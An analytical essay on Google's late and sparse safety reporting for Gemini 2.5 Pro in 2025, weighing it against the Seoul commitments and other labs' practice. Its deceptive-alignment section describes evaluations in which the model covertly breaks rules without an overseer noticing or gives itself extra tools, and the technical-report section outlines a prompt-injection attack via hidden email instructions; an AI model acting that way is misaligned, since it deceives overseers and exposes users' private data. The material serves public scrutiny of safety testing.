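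A month's delay does little harm if the company finished its tests before the release and only needs time to write them up. It is much more dangerous if the company is still testing, and outsiders can't easily tell which is the case. A report published on release day at least proves that the tests in it were done before the release, but with a later report, readers have to trust the company about when it ran them.

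Google narrowly missed even this more lenient deadline, because its dangerous-capability results came three days after the month was up.

Another participant later referred Stein-Perlman to PauseAI's background document and to Google's admission to TIME that the UK AI Security Institute had received the model only after its release. He apologised for criticising the letter before he had read everything, and agreed that on balance Google had not fully complied with the Seoul commitments, though he said that perhaps he didn't care much about these particular ones. This is not good evidence that he conceded on timing, because the arguments that preceded it were mainly about outside testers and Google's silence about them, and he does not seem to have withdrawn his point about dates.

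### What outsiders could not know in the meantime

Within days of the launch, Shakeel Hashim, the editor of Transformer, called the release "one of the most irresponsible in recent memory". He noted that Google's announcement did not contain the word "safety".

His main argument does not depend on the pledges. AI companies were largely regulating themselves, so outsiders could enforce good practice only by reading what the companies published and criticising those that fell short. If a company publishes nothing, outsiders cannot tell whether it tested its model carefully or not at all. The missing report was therefore a problem even if Gemini 2.5 Pro was perfectly safe, because the public could not find out how much risk it was taking on.

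Hashim also cited a Wired report from that week as a reason not to take Google's testing on trust. Wired reported that Google had rushed product reviews and that several reviewers had quit because they felt the company hadn't fully addressed their concerns. But Hashim added that Google's trust and safety teams had since created new roles.

Google DeepMind had not answered Hashim's request for comment when he published. His strongest claim was that nobody knew whether Google had done any safety evaluations. By 3 April, Google had said publicly that it had tested the model, but outsiders had only its word for this and did not know what the tests covered or how the model had performed.

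After the first card came out, Kevin Bankston, the AI governance adviser who called it "meager", wrote on X that its lateness and gaps suggested Google had not finished its safety testing. Kahn and Nolan reported that he also allowed for another explanation, that Google might have finished the tests and adopted a new policy of withholding the results until all users had the model. Bankston could not tell from the published documents whether Google had not finished testing or had only failed to be open about the results.

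Developers and businesses could see the benchmark scores from the first day, but for three weeks they had no model card to check for limitations. Security officials and the operators of hospitals or power networks had more reason to care about the results published on 28 April, in which, according to TIME, Google found "significant" though not yet dangerous improvements in areas including hacking. Until then, Google had published nothing about its tests that could have helped them prepare for such an improvement. Some officials may have learned more in private, since the Seoul text encourages companies to share sensitive findings with governments, but that would not have helped hospitals.

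### How other companies reported in 2025

Google was not the only signatory of the Seoul commitments to publish late or not at all. The table gives the delays for some prominent releases that year.

| Model or tool | Company | Released | Days until the safety report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Research | OpenAI | February | 22, by TIME's count |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | 25 March | 22 for the first card, 34 for the dangerous-capability results |
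| Llama 4 | Meta | April | No significant delay reported, but critics found the card too thin |
| GPT-4.1 | OpenAI | April | OpenAI said it would not publish one |
| o3 and o4-mini | OpenAI | 16 April | 0 |
| Grok 4 | xAI | 9 July | 42 |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | August | 0 |

OpenAI's Deep Research, a tool that searches the web and writes reports, is the closest parallel to Gemini 2.5 Pro. OpenAI told TIME that it had done "rigorous safety testing" before the release, much as Google did. Unlike Google, OpenAI gave Hashim some information about its tests when he asked.

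The GPT-4.1 case is arguably worse than Google's. OpenAI denied that GPT-4.1 was a frontier model but advertised it as more capable than its older GPT-4o. OpenAI's tests of GPT-4o had found some risks, though below the level at which the company would have withheld the model. Kahn and Nolan pointed out that nobody outside OpenAI could know whether GPT-4.1 had passed that level.

The complaint about Llama 4 concerned the content of Meta's model card, which Kahn and Nolan compared in length and detail to Google's first one. Meta avoided Google's delay but not the criticism Google received after releasing its card.

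The longest delay in the table is xAI's. Microsoft, which offers Grok 4 through Azure, gives the model's release date as 9 July. Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*, wrote on 17 July that xAI had launched it without a system card. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) is dated 20 August. TIME seems to have missed the card, since it wrote on 29 August that xAI had yet to release any safety report for Grok 4. In *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, Stein-Perlman wrote that xAI had "finally published" its first model card, which he called disappointing.

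Grok 4 also shows why customers might want such information early. Microsoft ran its own evaluations and found the model less aligned than others it offered directly through Azure, with a higher risk of harmful output and lower scores on resisting jailbreaks (prompts meant to get around a model's safeguards). xAI kept publishing model cards, and the *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (November 2025) describes safety testing before deployment.

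### Whether common practice excuses the delay

Stein-Perlman thought other companies deserved the criticism more. He ranked Google third at worst for publishing evaluation results, with Meta and xAI far behind. Joseph Miller, director of PauseAI's British branch, told TIME that his group was also concerned about other apparent violations but had focused on Google because Google DeepMind is based in London. That is a reasonable way for British campaigners to choose a target, but it means the letter doesn't show which company behaved worst.

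The record doesn't support excusing Google on the grounds that the signatories all understood "publicly report" to allow several weeks. That argument would be plausible if nearly all of them had taken that long. But OpenAI released o3 and o4-mini with a safety report on the day Google published its first, incomplete card for a model already three weeks old, and it released GPT-5 with a safety report in August. Same-day reports were therefore possible for leading models in 2025, and OpenAI's delays look more like exceptions than a settled practice. The Seoul companies had also affirmed "current best practices", which is a higher standard than average practice.

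The other lapses arguably also make Google's worse. Companies sign joint pledges partly because each fears falling behind if it takes more care than its rivals. Sandra Wachter, a professor at the Oxford Internet Institute, told Nolan and Kahn that the pressure to be first and fastest had grown and that safety standards were falling across the industry. When a leading company publishes late with few consequences, its rivals have less reason to delay their own launches. OpenAI included similar reasoning in its safety policy that April, when, according to Kahn and Nolan, it said it would consider releasing a model that posed a "critical risk" if a competitor had already released a similar one.

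This argument is plausible, but the order of events doesn't show that Google influenced anyone. OpenAI's delay with Deep Research came before Google's, and xAI had no practice of publishing model cards to abandon. Common practice perhaps makes Google's conduct a little less blameworthy, but it doesn't change what Google promised.

### Google's record on the White House pledge

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang et al., 2025) is the most systematic comparison of companies' records. It favours Google but covers an earlier period. It scored the 16 companies that had signed the White House commitments, a group that did not include xAI.

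The researchers divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the text. They looked for evidence in what the companies had published and ignored leaks and press reports. Two of them independently scored every company on every indicator, which made 480 decisions. They agreed on 363, or 75.6%, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion. A zero means only that the team did not find enough public evidence, so a company could have kept a promise privately and still scored zero for it.

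Google came third with 76.7%, behind OpenAI with 83.3% and Anthropic with 80%. The average was 53%. Google met six of the seven indicators on public reporting, all except publishing the results of adversarial testing. All 16 companies reported their models' capabilities, which Wang and colleagues attribute to market forces. Only five, including Google, got credit for reporting safety evaluations.

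Google's defenders can't use this score to answer the charge about Gemini 2.5 Pro, because the researchers stopped gathering evidence on 31 December 2024, twelve weeks before the release. Also, none of their 30 indicators measures how long a company took to publish. That fits Stein-Perlman's literal reading, since the researchers took the indicators from the text of the pledge, which has no deadline.

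The team scored each company's flagship model as it stood on a single day, so the method penalises a late report only if that day falls before the company publishes it. If the team had scored Gemini 2.5 Pro as Google's flagship on 31 March 2025, they would have found no published safety evaluations. A month later, they would have found some, and Google's score would not have shown that it had published them late.

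Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments specify what evidence would show that a company has fulfilled them. For reports, the obvious addition is a publication deadline, which some later laws include.

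## What the successive model cards said

Google's critics objected to the contents of the first model card as well as its timing. Google replaced that card at least three times by the end of June and added a technical report. It also changed its safety figures, even for the same version of the model.

### The 16 April card

The first card has eight pages including the cover, as TIME reported. Fortune counted six, perhaps because it left out the cover and the last page, which holds little more than a short list of safety measures.

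Safety takes up about two of the eight pages. On the others, Google described the model's design, training data and hardware, and compared its actual scores on twelve benchmarks with those of five rival models. On GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro got 84.0% on a single attempt, against 80.2% for xAI's Grok 3 and 78.2% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

Google disclosed less about safety. It gave five scores from automated tests, each reported only as a change from Gemini 1.5 Pro 002, a Google model two generations older. Gemini 2.5 Pro broke Google's content rules less often on text prompts (−3.6%), multilingual prompts (−2.1%) and prompts with images (−4.2%). Its tone when refusing requests improved (+5.7%), as did its ability to follow instructions while staying within the rules (+12.6%). Google called these "absolute" percentage changes, which presumably means percentage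 points.

The other safety tests got even less space. Google wrote that the model had "low violation rates" in its assurance evaluations but did not give the rates. It listed the Frontier Safety Framework evaluations, which test for dangerous capabilities, among the kinds of testing it had done, but gave no results. Under "Known Safety Limitations" it mentioned only that the model sometimes refused harmless requests and could sound "preachy".

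### What a relative score hides

The April card reported a fall of 3.6 percentage points without giving the older model's violation rate, so readers could not tell how large the improvement was in relative terms. A fall from 5% to 1.4% of tests would mean Google had eliminated almost three quarters of the violations, while a fall from 40% to 36.4% would mean it had eliminated less than a tenth.

The choice of baseline can also hide a decline from one model to the next. In its June technical report, Google compared two smaller models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and its successor Gemini 2.5 Flash, with the same 1.5 model. On English text prompts, 2.0 Flash broke the rules 12.7 points less often than the baseline and 2.5 Flash 8.2 points less often. The newer model therefore did 4.5 points worse than the one it replaced, though both improved on the baseline. Google explained that its 2.0 models had refused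 too many harmless requests, so it had trained the 2.5 models to be more willing to answer. That may well be a good trade, but readers could not have seen the decline from the 2.5 Flash figure alone. Google did not publish the same comparison for 2.0 Pro and 2.5 Pro.

A single score also combines very different failures. Google's content rules cover child sexual abuse, hate speech, suicide promotion and medical advice that contradicts the scientific consensus. The overall number of violations could fall while one of the worst kinds became more common.

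### Criticism of the first card

Kevin Bankston's complaint about "meager documentation" was partly about missing results. According to Kahn and Nolan, his example was red-teaming, which includes attempts to trick the model into giving instructions for a bioweapon. He also disliked Google's statement that it would publish a fuller safety report "once per model family". He thought this might mean Google would stop publishing results for fine-tuned versions, such as one adapted for cybersecurity, which can behave very differently from the original model.

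Google partly answered that last worry in May, when it published separate figures for the second preview, which had better coding skills. But it had repeated only some of the tests on that version, and it relied on the March results for most of the dangerous capabilities.

Gülen (2025), in *Experts say Gemini 2.5 safety report is too thin*, cited two more critics. Peter Wildeford, co-founder of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, said there was too little information to verify whether Google was keeping its public safety commitments. Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project doubted that Google was committed to timely reports. Google had announced Gemini 2.5 Flash, a smaller model, the week before and had not yet published a report on it, though a spokesperson said one was "coming soon".

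Gülen wrote that both men were disappointed that the card didn't mention the Frontier Safety Framework. The card dated 16 April does mention it, in the list of tests. They may have overlooked the line, or Google may have added it after they read the card. The mention makes little difference to their argument, because knowing that Google has a testing policy doesn't tell readers how the model did on the tests.

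Wildeford was right about dangerous capabilities, since the card contained nothing about them that an outsider could check. The card did better on the Seoul promise to report a model's capabilities, limitations and appropriate uses. Google listed suitable uses, such as advanced coding, and general weaknesses, such as hallucinations and poor causal reasoning. These entries were generic enough to fit almost any language model of the time.

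### The expanded card

In the April card, Google had promised separate reports on dangerous capabilities. On 28 April it put the results for Gemini 2.5 Pro in the card itself instead, and by 9 May it had dropped the promise from the card's introduction. Google DeepMind later published a separate framework report for Gemini 3 Pro. The 9 May edition has 17 numbered pages, ten of them about the framework, so TIME's "17-page document" was probably the whole expanded card and not just the addition.

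Google concluded that the model had not reached a critical capability level in any of the four areas. In the 9 May edition, Google also recalculated the March version's score for machine-learning research and replaced its deceptive-alignment results with ones from improved tests.

### Cybersecurity

Google tested the model's hacking skills with "capture the flag" challenges, in which the model has to break into a simulated server and find hidden information. Google graded the challenges as easy (the level of a college student), medium (a graduate student) or hard (an experienced security professional).

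Google used two sets of challenges because they measure different things. A model that does badly on the older set, the offence suite, can't carry out a whole attack by itself, but it might still speed up a human attacker at a stage the suite doesn't cover. Google therefore built a broader benchmark from an outside vendor's challenges, covering reconnaissance, making hacking tools, using them, and staying hidden. The May card gives the number of these challenges as 50, but the scores add up to 48, as does the count in the technical report.

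| Challenges solved | March version | May version | June technical report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offence suite, easy | 75 of 76 | Not reported | 74 of 76 |
| Offence suite, medium | 10 of 13 | Not reported | 11 of 13 |
| Offence suite, hard | 1 of 13 | Not reported | 1 of 13 |
| Broader benchmark, easy | 6 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 7 of 8 |
| Broader benchmark, medium | 11 of 28 | 13 of 28 | 14 of 28 |
| Broader benchmark, hard | 4 of 12 | 4 of 12 | 6 of 12 |

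Google defines two critical levels for cybersecurity. A model reaches the first, Cyber Autonomy Level 1, if it can drastically cut the cost of complete attacks on poorly defended organisations. It reaches the second, Cyber Uplift Level 1, if its help cuts the cost of high-impact attacks to a tenth or less of what they would cost with 2024 AI tools. Google's examples of such attacks include large-scale damage to critical national infrastructure.

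The March version crossed the alert threshold for Cyber Uplift Level 1 but did not reach the critical level itself. Google thought new versions might reach that level "in the next few months" and said it was putting a response plan in place. Google repeated some of the cyber tests on the May version and found that it had not reached the critical level either.

Google did not publish the alert threshold. In *New website analyzing AI companies' model evals*, Stein-Perlman concluded that the model had apparently triggered the alert by solving four of the twelve hard challenges. He thought the tests were good but suspected that Google had not elicited the model's full abilities, and he expected much higher scores with better tools. If so, the model might already have been dangerous. AI Lab Watch's *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, a later post by Stein-Perlman, accepted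 that the scores were low enough to suggest the model was safe, but objected that Google had not explained what result would change its conclusion.

In the technical report, Google filled in some of the missing details. The model could run commands and Python scripts, and it got between 10 and 50 attempts at each challenge. Google counted a challenge as solved if at least one attempt succeeded.

This is a sensible way to test for danger, because a real attacker can also keep trying. But it gives an advantage to models that get more attempts. On the broader benchmark, Google gave Gemini 2.5 Pro 30 to 50 attempts per challenge and the other models 10 to 30. A model that succeeds at a challenge one time in twenty has a 40% chance of getting credit for it with 10 attempts and a 92% chance with 50. So part of Gemini 2.5 Pro's lead over earlier Gemini models may come from the extra attempts.

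The same caution applies to the rise from four hard challenges solved to six, because two more out of twelve is a small difference and the May card does not give the number of attempts behind the earlier score. Google wrote that the model showed "surprisingly high aptitude" at these challenges. It also softened its reassurance, writing in May that the model "still struggles with most of" them and in June that it struggled with "many".

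Google reported that the later Gemini 3.1 Pro had also reached the cyber alert threshold but not the critical level, according to ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, a third-party record of Google's documents. This is mildly reassuring about Gemini 2.5 Pro, a much weaker model, though it would be more reassuring if outsiders knew where the critical level was.

### Machine-learning research

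To test whether the model could speed up AI development, Google used RE-Bench, a set of seven research tasks that each take a skilled person several hours. One task is to make a training script run faster without changing the model it produces. Google left out two tasks that need internet access.

The benchmark normalises a model's result on each task, *y*, to a score of (*y* − *s*) / (*r* − *s*), where *s* is the result of the poor solution the model starts from and *r* is the result of a good solution by the task's author. A model that makes no progress scores 0, and one that matches the author scores 1.

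The 9 May card seems to contradict itself. The summary table gives an average score of 0.73, but a few pages later the card states that the model achieved "roughly 10-30%" of human expert performance on average.

Google probably changed how it calculated the score without updating the text. It noted in that edition that it had recalculated the score using the method of METR, the research organisation that created RE-Bench, but it didn't give the old score. According to AI Lab Watch, Google first reported about 0.15, counting a single attempt at each task, then got about 0.72 by allowing several attempts. The old score falls within the 10–30% range, and the new one nearly matches the figure in the table.

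METR's method allows a total of 32 hours per task, split into many short runs or fewer long ones. Google tried 43 runs of 45 minutes and 16 runs of two hours. In general only the best run counts, which can raise the score far above the average. For example, a model might match the author's solution, scoring 1, in one run out of ten and score 0.1 in the others. Its average would be 0.19, but in 43 runs it would have a 99% chance of scoring 1 at least once.

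The low figure describes a typical attempt, and the high figure describes what someone could get by running the model many times and keeping the best result. The high figure is more useful for judging danger, because a company that wanted to automate its research would run the model that way. Part of the gap may also come from scoring the model against the author's solution, which human experts can beat. Google noted in May that the model sometimes matched or exceeded that solution but was still "some distance from human experts".

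By June the gap between the model and humans had narrowed. In the technical report, the model's best solutions scored between 50% and 125% of the best human-written ones, and it beat the humans on two tasks. Google changed its argument for safety accordingly. In May it had pointed to the model's poor median performance, which suggested that the model could not do much of a researcher's job. In June it explained that it had set the alert threshold above human performance because these tasks are short, need little background knowledge and are especially easy for AI.

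That view of the benchmark is reasonable, but Google published it only after the model had outperformed people on some of the tasks. Google also did not give the threshold, so readers have to trust that it had set one beforehand.

Google was also less certain about this area than its summary table suggests. One of the two critical levels concerns a model that substantially accelerates AI progress, for example by doubling its speed. Google had no dedicated test for this level and answered "Likely no" in the text, but marked it as not reached in the table.

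### Deceptive alignment

Google tested two abilities that a model would need to work against its overseers. The first is stealth. Testers give the model a devious goal and see whether it can achieve it without raising suspicion. In one challenge, the model handles customer-support requests and can resolve more of them by breaking company rules, but an overseer must not catch it. The second is situational awareness, the model's ability to understand and change its own set-up. For instance, it might have to turn off a swear-word filter to write an angry email.

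These tests show what a model can do when asked to be devious, but not whether it would behave that way unprompted.

The March version solved two of the five stealth challenges and two of the eleven on situational awareness. Google described only a few of the tasks in the card and left the details to a separate paper. Google reported that the model succeeded about 45% of the time on one stealth challenge and about 35% on another, similar to human performance. The model's best success rate on situational awareness was 46%, on a task where it had to give itself access to more tools.

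What counts as solving a challenge is unclear. Google wrote that the model had no successes in 50 trials on eight of the eleven awareness challenges, so it must have succeeded at least once on each of the other three, but Google credits it with solving only two. A single success counted as solving a challenge in the cyber tests, but evidently not in the awareness tests.

In the technical report, Google repeated the deceptive-alignment results of two out of five and two out of eleven under a heading that covers versions up to 5 June. But it said in the text that it ran these tests on the March version. It reported no new deceptive-alignment results for the model that became generally available.

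### Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons

Google relied mainly on expert judgement in this area. Specialists asked the model open-ended questions about biological, radiological and nuclear topics. Some were questions a beginner might ask, and others could only be answered by someone with a doctorate and years of experience. The specialists found that the model's answers were often accurate and detailed, and that some were "potentially actionable". But the model did not "consistently or completely" get a user past the hardest steps, which Google calls "key bottleneck stages", so Google concluded that it was below the critical level.

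Google did not publish the number of questions, any scores or an example. It also asked no open-ended questions about chemical weapons in its own tests and left chemistry to outside testers.

The card does give results from six multiple-choice tests in biology and chemistry, and the model beat earlier Gemini models on all of them. Google explained that someone planning an attack would need the knowledge in these tests and much more besides. A model that fails the tests is therefore probably safe, but passing them doesn't show whether a model is safe.

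Whether Gemini 2.5 Pro passed matters a great deal, but Google gave readers no way to judge because it compared the model only with its own earlier models. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) compares the same six results, from the card Google published on 27 June, with human experts' scores from other studies. Gemini 2.5 Pro beat the experts on three tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the other three.

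The virology comparison is unfair to the human experts, who had to pick every correct answer to a question while the model had to pick only one. Even so, the model did well enough overall that the multiple-choice tests can hardly have ruled out danger. That leaves the specialists' judgement, the evidence Google described least. Stein-Perlman similarly complained in the AI Lab Watch post that he couldn't tell whether Google thought the model was weaker than an expert or thought it was safe even if it was stronger.

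Reed and colleagues also scored the card against STREAM, a checklist for reporting such tests that all three had helped write. Google met, at least in part, no more than 5 of 19 applicable criteria for any one test. Anthropic met up to 11 of 23 in its report on Claude Opus 4, and OpenAI met 11 of 20 for one of the tests in its report on o3. However, only Google gave labelled confidence intervals for the virology test. The checklist came out after all three reports, so none of the companies could have followed it, but the comparison shows that rivals were already publishing more detail than Google that spring.

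The AI Lab Watch post criticised OpenAI and Anthropic for not explaining how their biological results showed that their models were safe. OpenAI's o3 matched or beat human experts on most of the biological tests, but OpenAI did not explain how this fit its conclusion that the model was safe.

### Safety scores that changed between editions

Google also revised the five everyday safety scores. The table shows the changes from Gemini 1.5 Pro 002 reported in each document. Negative numbers are improvements in the first three rows, and positive numbers are improvements in the last two.

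| Test | March version, 16 April card | March version, 9 May card | May version, 9 May card | Gemini 2.5 Pro, June technical report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text prompts | −3.6% | −7.0% | −8.6% | −0.9% |
| Several languages | −2.1% | −2.14% | −1.87% | −3.5% |
| Image prompts | −4.2% | −0.8% | −2.8% | +1.8% |
| Tone | +5.7% | +5.7% | +7.9% | +18.4% |
| Instruction following | +12.6% | +4.3% | +10.9% | +14.8% |

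The first two columns of figures are the most revealing because both measure the same model against the same baseline. Within 23 days, the improvement on text prompts almost doubled, the improvement on images nearly vanished, and the improvement in instruction following shrank by two thirds.

Google said it keeps improving its tests by updating the prompts and adjusting the automated grader to reduce false positives and false negatives. It warned that the new scores were therefore "not directly comparable" with those in earlier cards.

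Two of the three large changes made the model look worse, so there is no reason to think Google was trying to flatter it. But the explanation also shows that readers could conclude little from the April scores. The score for text prompts moved by 3.4 points when Google changed the test, nearly as much as the 3.6-point improvement it had originally reported. Neither edition gave a margin of error or the number of prompts.

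The June figure for images is the only one in the table worse than the 1.5 model's. Google marked the two text tests as recently updated, so their new scores cannot be compared with the old ones. It did not mark the image test, so the later version may have broken the rules more often when given images. Google's staff checked the flagged answers by hand and wrote that nearly all were false alarms or "not egregious". The real violations were mostly sexually suggestive or hateful content that users had explicitly asked for, often in creative writing such as historical fiction.

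### What the technical report added

The 17 June report contains the first absolute violation rates for Gemini 2.5 Pro. They come from automated red-teaming, in which other Gemini models write prompts to provoke a bad answer, judge models score the result, and the attacking models use the scores to improve their next attempt. Under these attacks, Gemini 2.5 Pro broke the rules on dangerous content 24.3% of the time, compared with 43.5% for Gemini 1.5 Pro.

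Because the attackers were looking for the model's weak points, this result does not mean that it gave dangerous answers to a quarter of ordinary questions. But the result is much more informative than the relative scores. The same two models differed by only 0.9 points on Google's standard test with English text, and by 19 here. The result also shows that the newer model was far better than the old one but still failed often when attacked.

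Google's report also has results on prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model will read. Google's test used an email assistant. The attacker sends the user an email with hidden instructions to forward private information, such as a passport number. When the user asks for a summary of the email, the model may follow the hidden instructions.

Google built three kinds of automated attack and reported how often the best example of each succeeded. The rates for Gemini 2.5 Pro were 61.4%, 63.8% and 30.8%, all much lower than for Gemini 1.5 Pro. In the first two, the attacker could see how close each attempt was to succeeding, which a real attacker might not be able to do, so the third is probably the most realistic. Even a 31% success rate is high for a company considering connecting the model to its email. Customers would want to know about this kind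 of limitation early, but neither the April card nor the May card included it.

Some other additions concern fairness and privacy. Google found that its models were more likely to make unfounded guesses about people in photographs when those people had lighter skin. It also checked whether the models repeated their training data word for word, and found no personal information in the passages they had memorised. The report also has a section on testing by outside groups, which it does not name.

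### What mattered most in the missing results

The cyber alert was the most important omission from Google's first card. It was probably already in the 28 April edition, because Google labelled its May additions as updates and the alert is not among them. In that case, readers learned only 12 days after the first card that the model had triggered one of Google's own alerts.

Nothing in the section on safety limitations was false, but the omission made it misleading. A security team that read it on 16 April would have thought the model's main fault was being too cautious, when the model had just crossed a warning line for helping with serious cyberattacks.

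An alert threshold is an internal tool, set low on purpose. As Google could point out, crossing it doesn't make a model dangerous, and it doesn't prove that the release caused harm. But in Seoul the companies promised to monitor how close their models come to their risk thresholds and to be transparent about how they do this, and a crossed alert is about the clearest information on closeness that a company can have. Publishing it earlier wouldn't have helped attackers much, since Google soon published it anyway.

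Google might also not have had the result yet on 16 April, in which case it should have said that the tests were unfinished. Instead, it listed the framework evaluations among the testing it had done "prior to release". It had removed that phrase by 9 May.

The biological findings were the next most important omission. Transformer had raised the question of biological weapons soon after the launch, and Google did not answer it in the first card. Google did answer it in the expanded card, but gave little evidence that outsiders could check. The scores for machine-learning research and deceptive alignment mattered less to the public, because the model was further from causing harm in those areas and ordinary customers could have done little with the information.

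The charge that Google reported too little is fair for the 16 April card but much weaker for later editions. By 9 May, Google had published results in all four areas of its framework, admitted that the model had set off an alert, and corrected some of its own figures. But it still had not published the alert thresholds, so outsiders could see the model's scores but not how close most of them were to setting off another alert.

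## Whether the risks were assessed before release

Google's model cards and technical report describe how it tested Gemini 2.5 Pro but don't give the dates of the tests. The dates matter because Google promised in paragraph I of the Seoul commitments to assess a frontier model's risks before deploying it. Keeping that promise depends on when a company tests its model, not on whether it publishes the results.

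### What Google said about the timing

| Date in 2025 | Where | Tests in general | Dangerous-capability tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 April | Statement to *Fortune* | Development and assurance evaluations took place before release | Not mentioned |
| 16 April | First model card | Took place "prior to release" | Included in the list of those tests |
| 9 May | Updated card | Took place, with no timing given | In a separate section, with no timing given |
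| 17 June | Technical report | Assurance results went to the release review | Google ran the full set because the model had improved so much |

Only the statement to Nolan and Kahn clearly refers to the March release, because Google sent it before the paid preview existed. The spokesperson described the testing before release as "including" the two kinds named, so there may have been others. But if Google had already finished its dangerous-capability tests, it is odd that the spokesperson didn't mention them to reporters who were asking about a missing safety report.

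The omission matters because a model can do well on assurance evaluations, which check whether it follows Google's rules, and still be dangerous if a determined attacker gets it to break them.

The best evidence that Google ran both kinds of evaluation in time is the first card, where Google wrote that its evaluations and red-teaming "were held prior to release" and included the framework evaluations among them. Read literally, this means Google tested the model for dangerous capabilities before anyone outside the company could use it. However, the card was for the "Preview", which came out on 4 April, so "release" could mean that date rather than 25 March. Google also didn't specify whether it ran the framework evaluations on Gemini 2.5 Pro or on an earlier model.

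By 9 May the claim was weaker. Google now wrote only that the activities "were conducted", and it had moved the framework tests from the list to their own section. These changes could be ordinary editing, since the card now covered a second version of the model and had ten new pages about the framework, but they removed the only phrase that placed the framework tests before the release.

In the new section, Google also wrote that, after testing the previous generation, Gemini 2.0, it had been confident that the new model would probably stay below the critical capability levels. It used almost the same words about the second preview, which it had cleared in most areas based on the March version's results, without repeating the tests. This suggests that Google had likewise relied on an earlier model's results to release the March version, before it had a full set of results for that version,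 though it may only have been explaining its general method.

According to both model cards, Google's internal Responsibility and Safety Council reviewed early ethics and safety assessments and data from the assurance evaluations, and made the release decisions. Google did not list framework results among the evidence the council saw.

In the technical report, Google said for the first time that it ran the full set of framework tests because Gemini 2.5 Pro "showed marked improvements across the board" over Gemini 2.0 Pro. Google must have known about these improvements by 25 March, when it advertised the model's benchmark scores, but this doesn't show whether it ordered the tests before or after the launch.

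### How a test of one model can clear the next

Google's confidence about Gemini 2.5 depended on what its researchers call approximate continuity. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) defines this as the assumption that general AI capabilities grow fairly smoothly and predictably as developers add computing power, data and research effort, without large jumps relative to those inputs. Google cited the paper in the May model card to explain its testing schedule.

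Google sets each alert threshold below the critical level by the largest gain a model could plausibly make before the next round of tests. A model that scores below the threshold can therefore make that gain and still fall short of the critical level.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose the critical level is 80 points on a hacking test and Google expects models to gain at most 25 points between rounds. It would then set the alert threshold at 55. If the current model scores 45, its successor should score no more than 70, so Google can release the successor without repeating the test.

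If the successor gained 40 points instead, it would score 85. Google would then have released a model above the critical level without warning, because the test that would have shown this wasn't due yet.

The method can also fail without a jump. If the testers didn't elicit the current model's full ability, its real ability might be 60 points rather than 45. The model should then have set off the alert, and an ordinary gain of 25 points would take its successor to 85.

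Shah and colleagues accept that models may improve suddenly, on three conditions. A model must not go from complete failure at a task to reliable success in one step, sudden improvements must be rare enough for the company to deal with at reasonable expense, and each must be confined to a narrow ability. The last condition matters because real attacks require many skills, so a model that suddenly improves at one will probably still be limited by the others. They add that the safety margin must be wider when progress is less predictable.

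The margin may have to be quite wide. Shah and colleagues cite research in which forecasts of scores on broad benchmarks were off by up to 20 percentage points when extrapolated over a tenfold increase in computing power. An error of that size would use up most of the margin in the invented example. Performance on individual tasks is harder to predict, though Shah and colleagues found only a few cases in which a model jumped from chance to above 90%. Google's hacking challenges test a fairly narrow set of skills, so scores on them may be less predictable than scores on general benchmarks.

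The assumption is about computing power, data and research effort, and Shah and colleagues explicitly make no assumption about how fast AI improves from month to month. A regular testing schedule is therefore safe only if Google knows how much its inputs will grow before the next round. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) makes some allowance for this, since Google may test more often or move the thresholds if progress outpaces the buffer. But Google promised only to test its most powerful models "regularly", without saying how often.

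### A defence from inside Google DeepMind

Rohin Shah, the paper's lead author and Google DeepMind's head of AGI safety and alignment, defended the method in an interview on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation. The host, Wiblin, said it was recorded on 4 December 2025. Shah stressed that he was speaking only for himself.

He thought requiring these tests before every release did more harm than good. Companies want to launch a model as soon as they have it, so tests that hold up a launch have to be quick. Safety staff could probably design better ones with more time. He also saw little benefit in the requirement, because AI progress is continuous enough for a company to rely on its tests of the previous model, or on tests from a month earlier, if it leaves a reasonable buffer. He said Google's framework had worked this way since its first version.

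But Shah made an exception for a model's tendency to behave badly, rather than its ability to. Small changes late in training can greatly alter a model's behaviour, so good results for the last version offer little reassurance about the next. He said that before any launch, Google tests for present-day harms, such as helping to write suicide notes or inciting violence, and holds the model back if the results are bad enough.

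This fits the April statement to *Fortune* very well. Going by Shah's account, Google would have finished the assurance evaluations before releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro and run the framework tests whenever they were due. But he was describing Google's general practice and did not say when it had tested this model. No one else at Google DeepMind appears to have given the dates publicly either.

Shah's point about rushed tests is a good one, but Google could address it without leaving the tests until after the release. It could test a nearly finished version during training and then check that the final version is not much more capable. Its framework already provides for assessing risks before and during training "where appropriate".

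### What the cyber alert implies for the method

Google had predicted from the Gemini 2.0 results that Gemini 2.5 Pro would stay below the critical levels. In Google's own tests it did, although it set off a cyber alert. The correct prediction counts modestly in favour of the method. In the invented example, this would be like a model rising from 45 points to 60, past the alert at 55 but well below the critical level at 80.

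One correct prediction is weak evidence, however, because most new models would stay below a critical level even if Google estimated growth poorly. Since Google did not publish the threshold, outsiders can't tell whether the model had used up a tenth of the buffer or nearly all of it.

The older results also supported the prediction better in some areas than in others. Google wrote that it had "significantly improved" its deceptive-alignment tests since evaluating Gemini 2.0, so much that the results were no longer comparable. Its confidence about Gemini 2.5 in that area was therefore based on tests it had since found reason to replace.

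Once the alert had gone off, Google could no longer use the method for that kind of cyberattack. The successor to a model already past the threshold might reach the critical level before the next round of tests, so Google has to test the successor itself. Google repeated some of the cyber tests on the second preview, which it released on 6 May. It reported the results on 9 May but did not say whether it had them before the release.

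Google thought the model had improved enough by its first release to need a full round of tests. In its framework, Google says it intends to test on a regular schedule and also to evaluate any top model that could represent "an exceptional increase in capabilities over previous models". "Marked improvements across the board" seem to fit that description. They also seem to conflict with the condition that sudden gains should be narrow, although Google may have expected these gains from the extra computing power and research.

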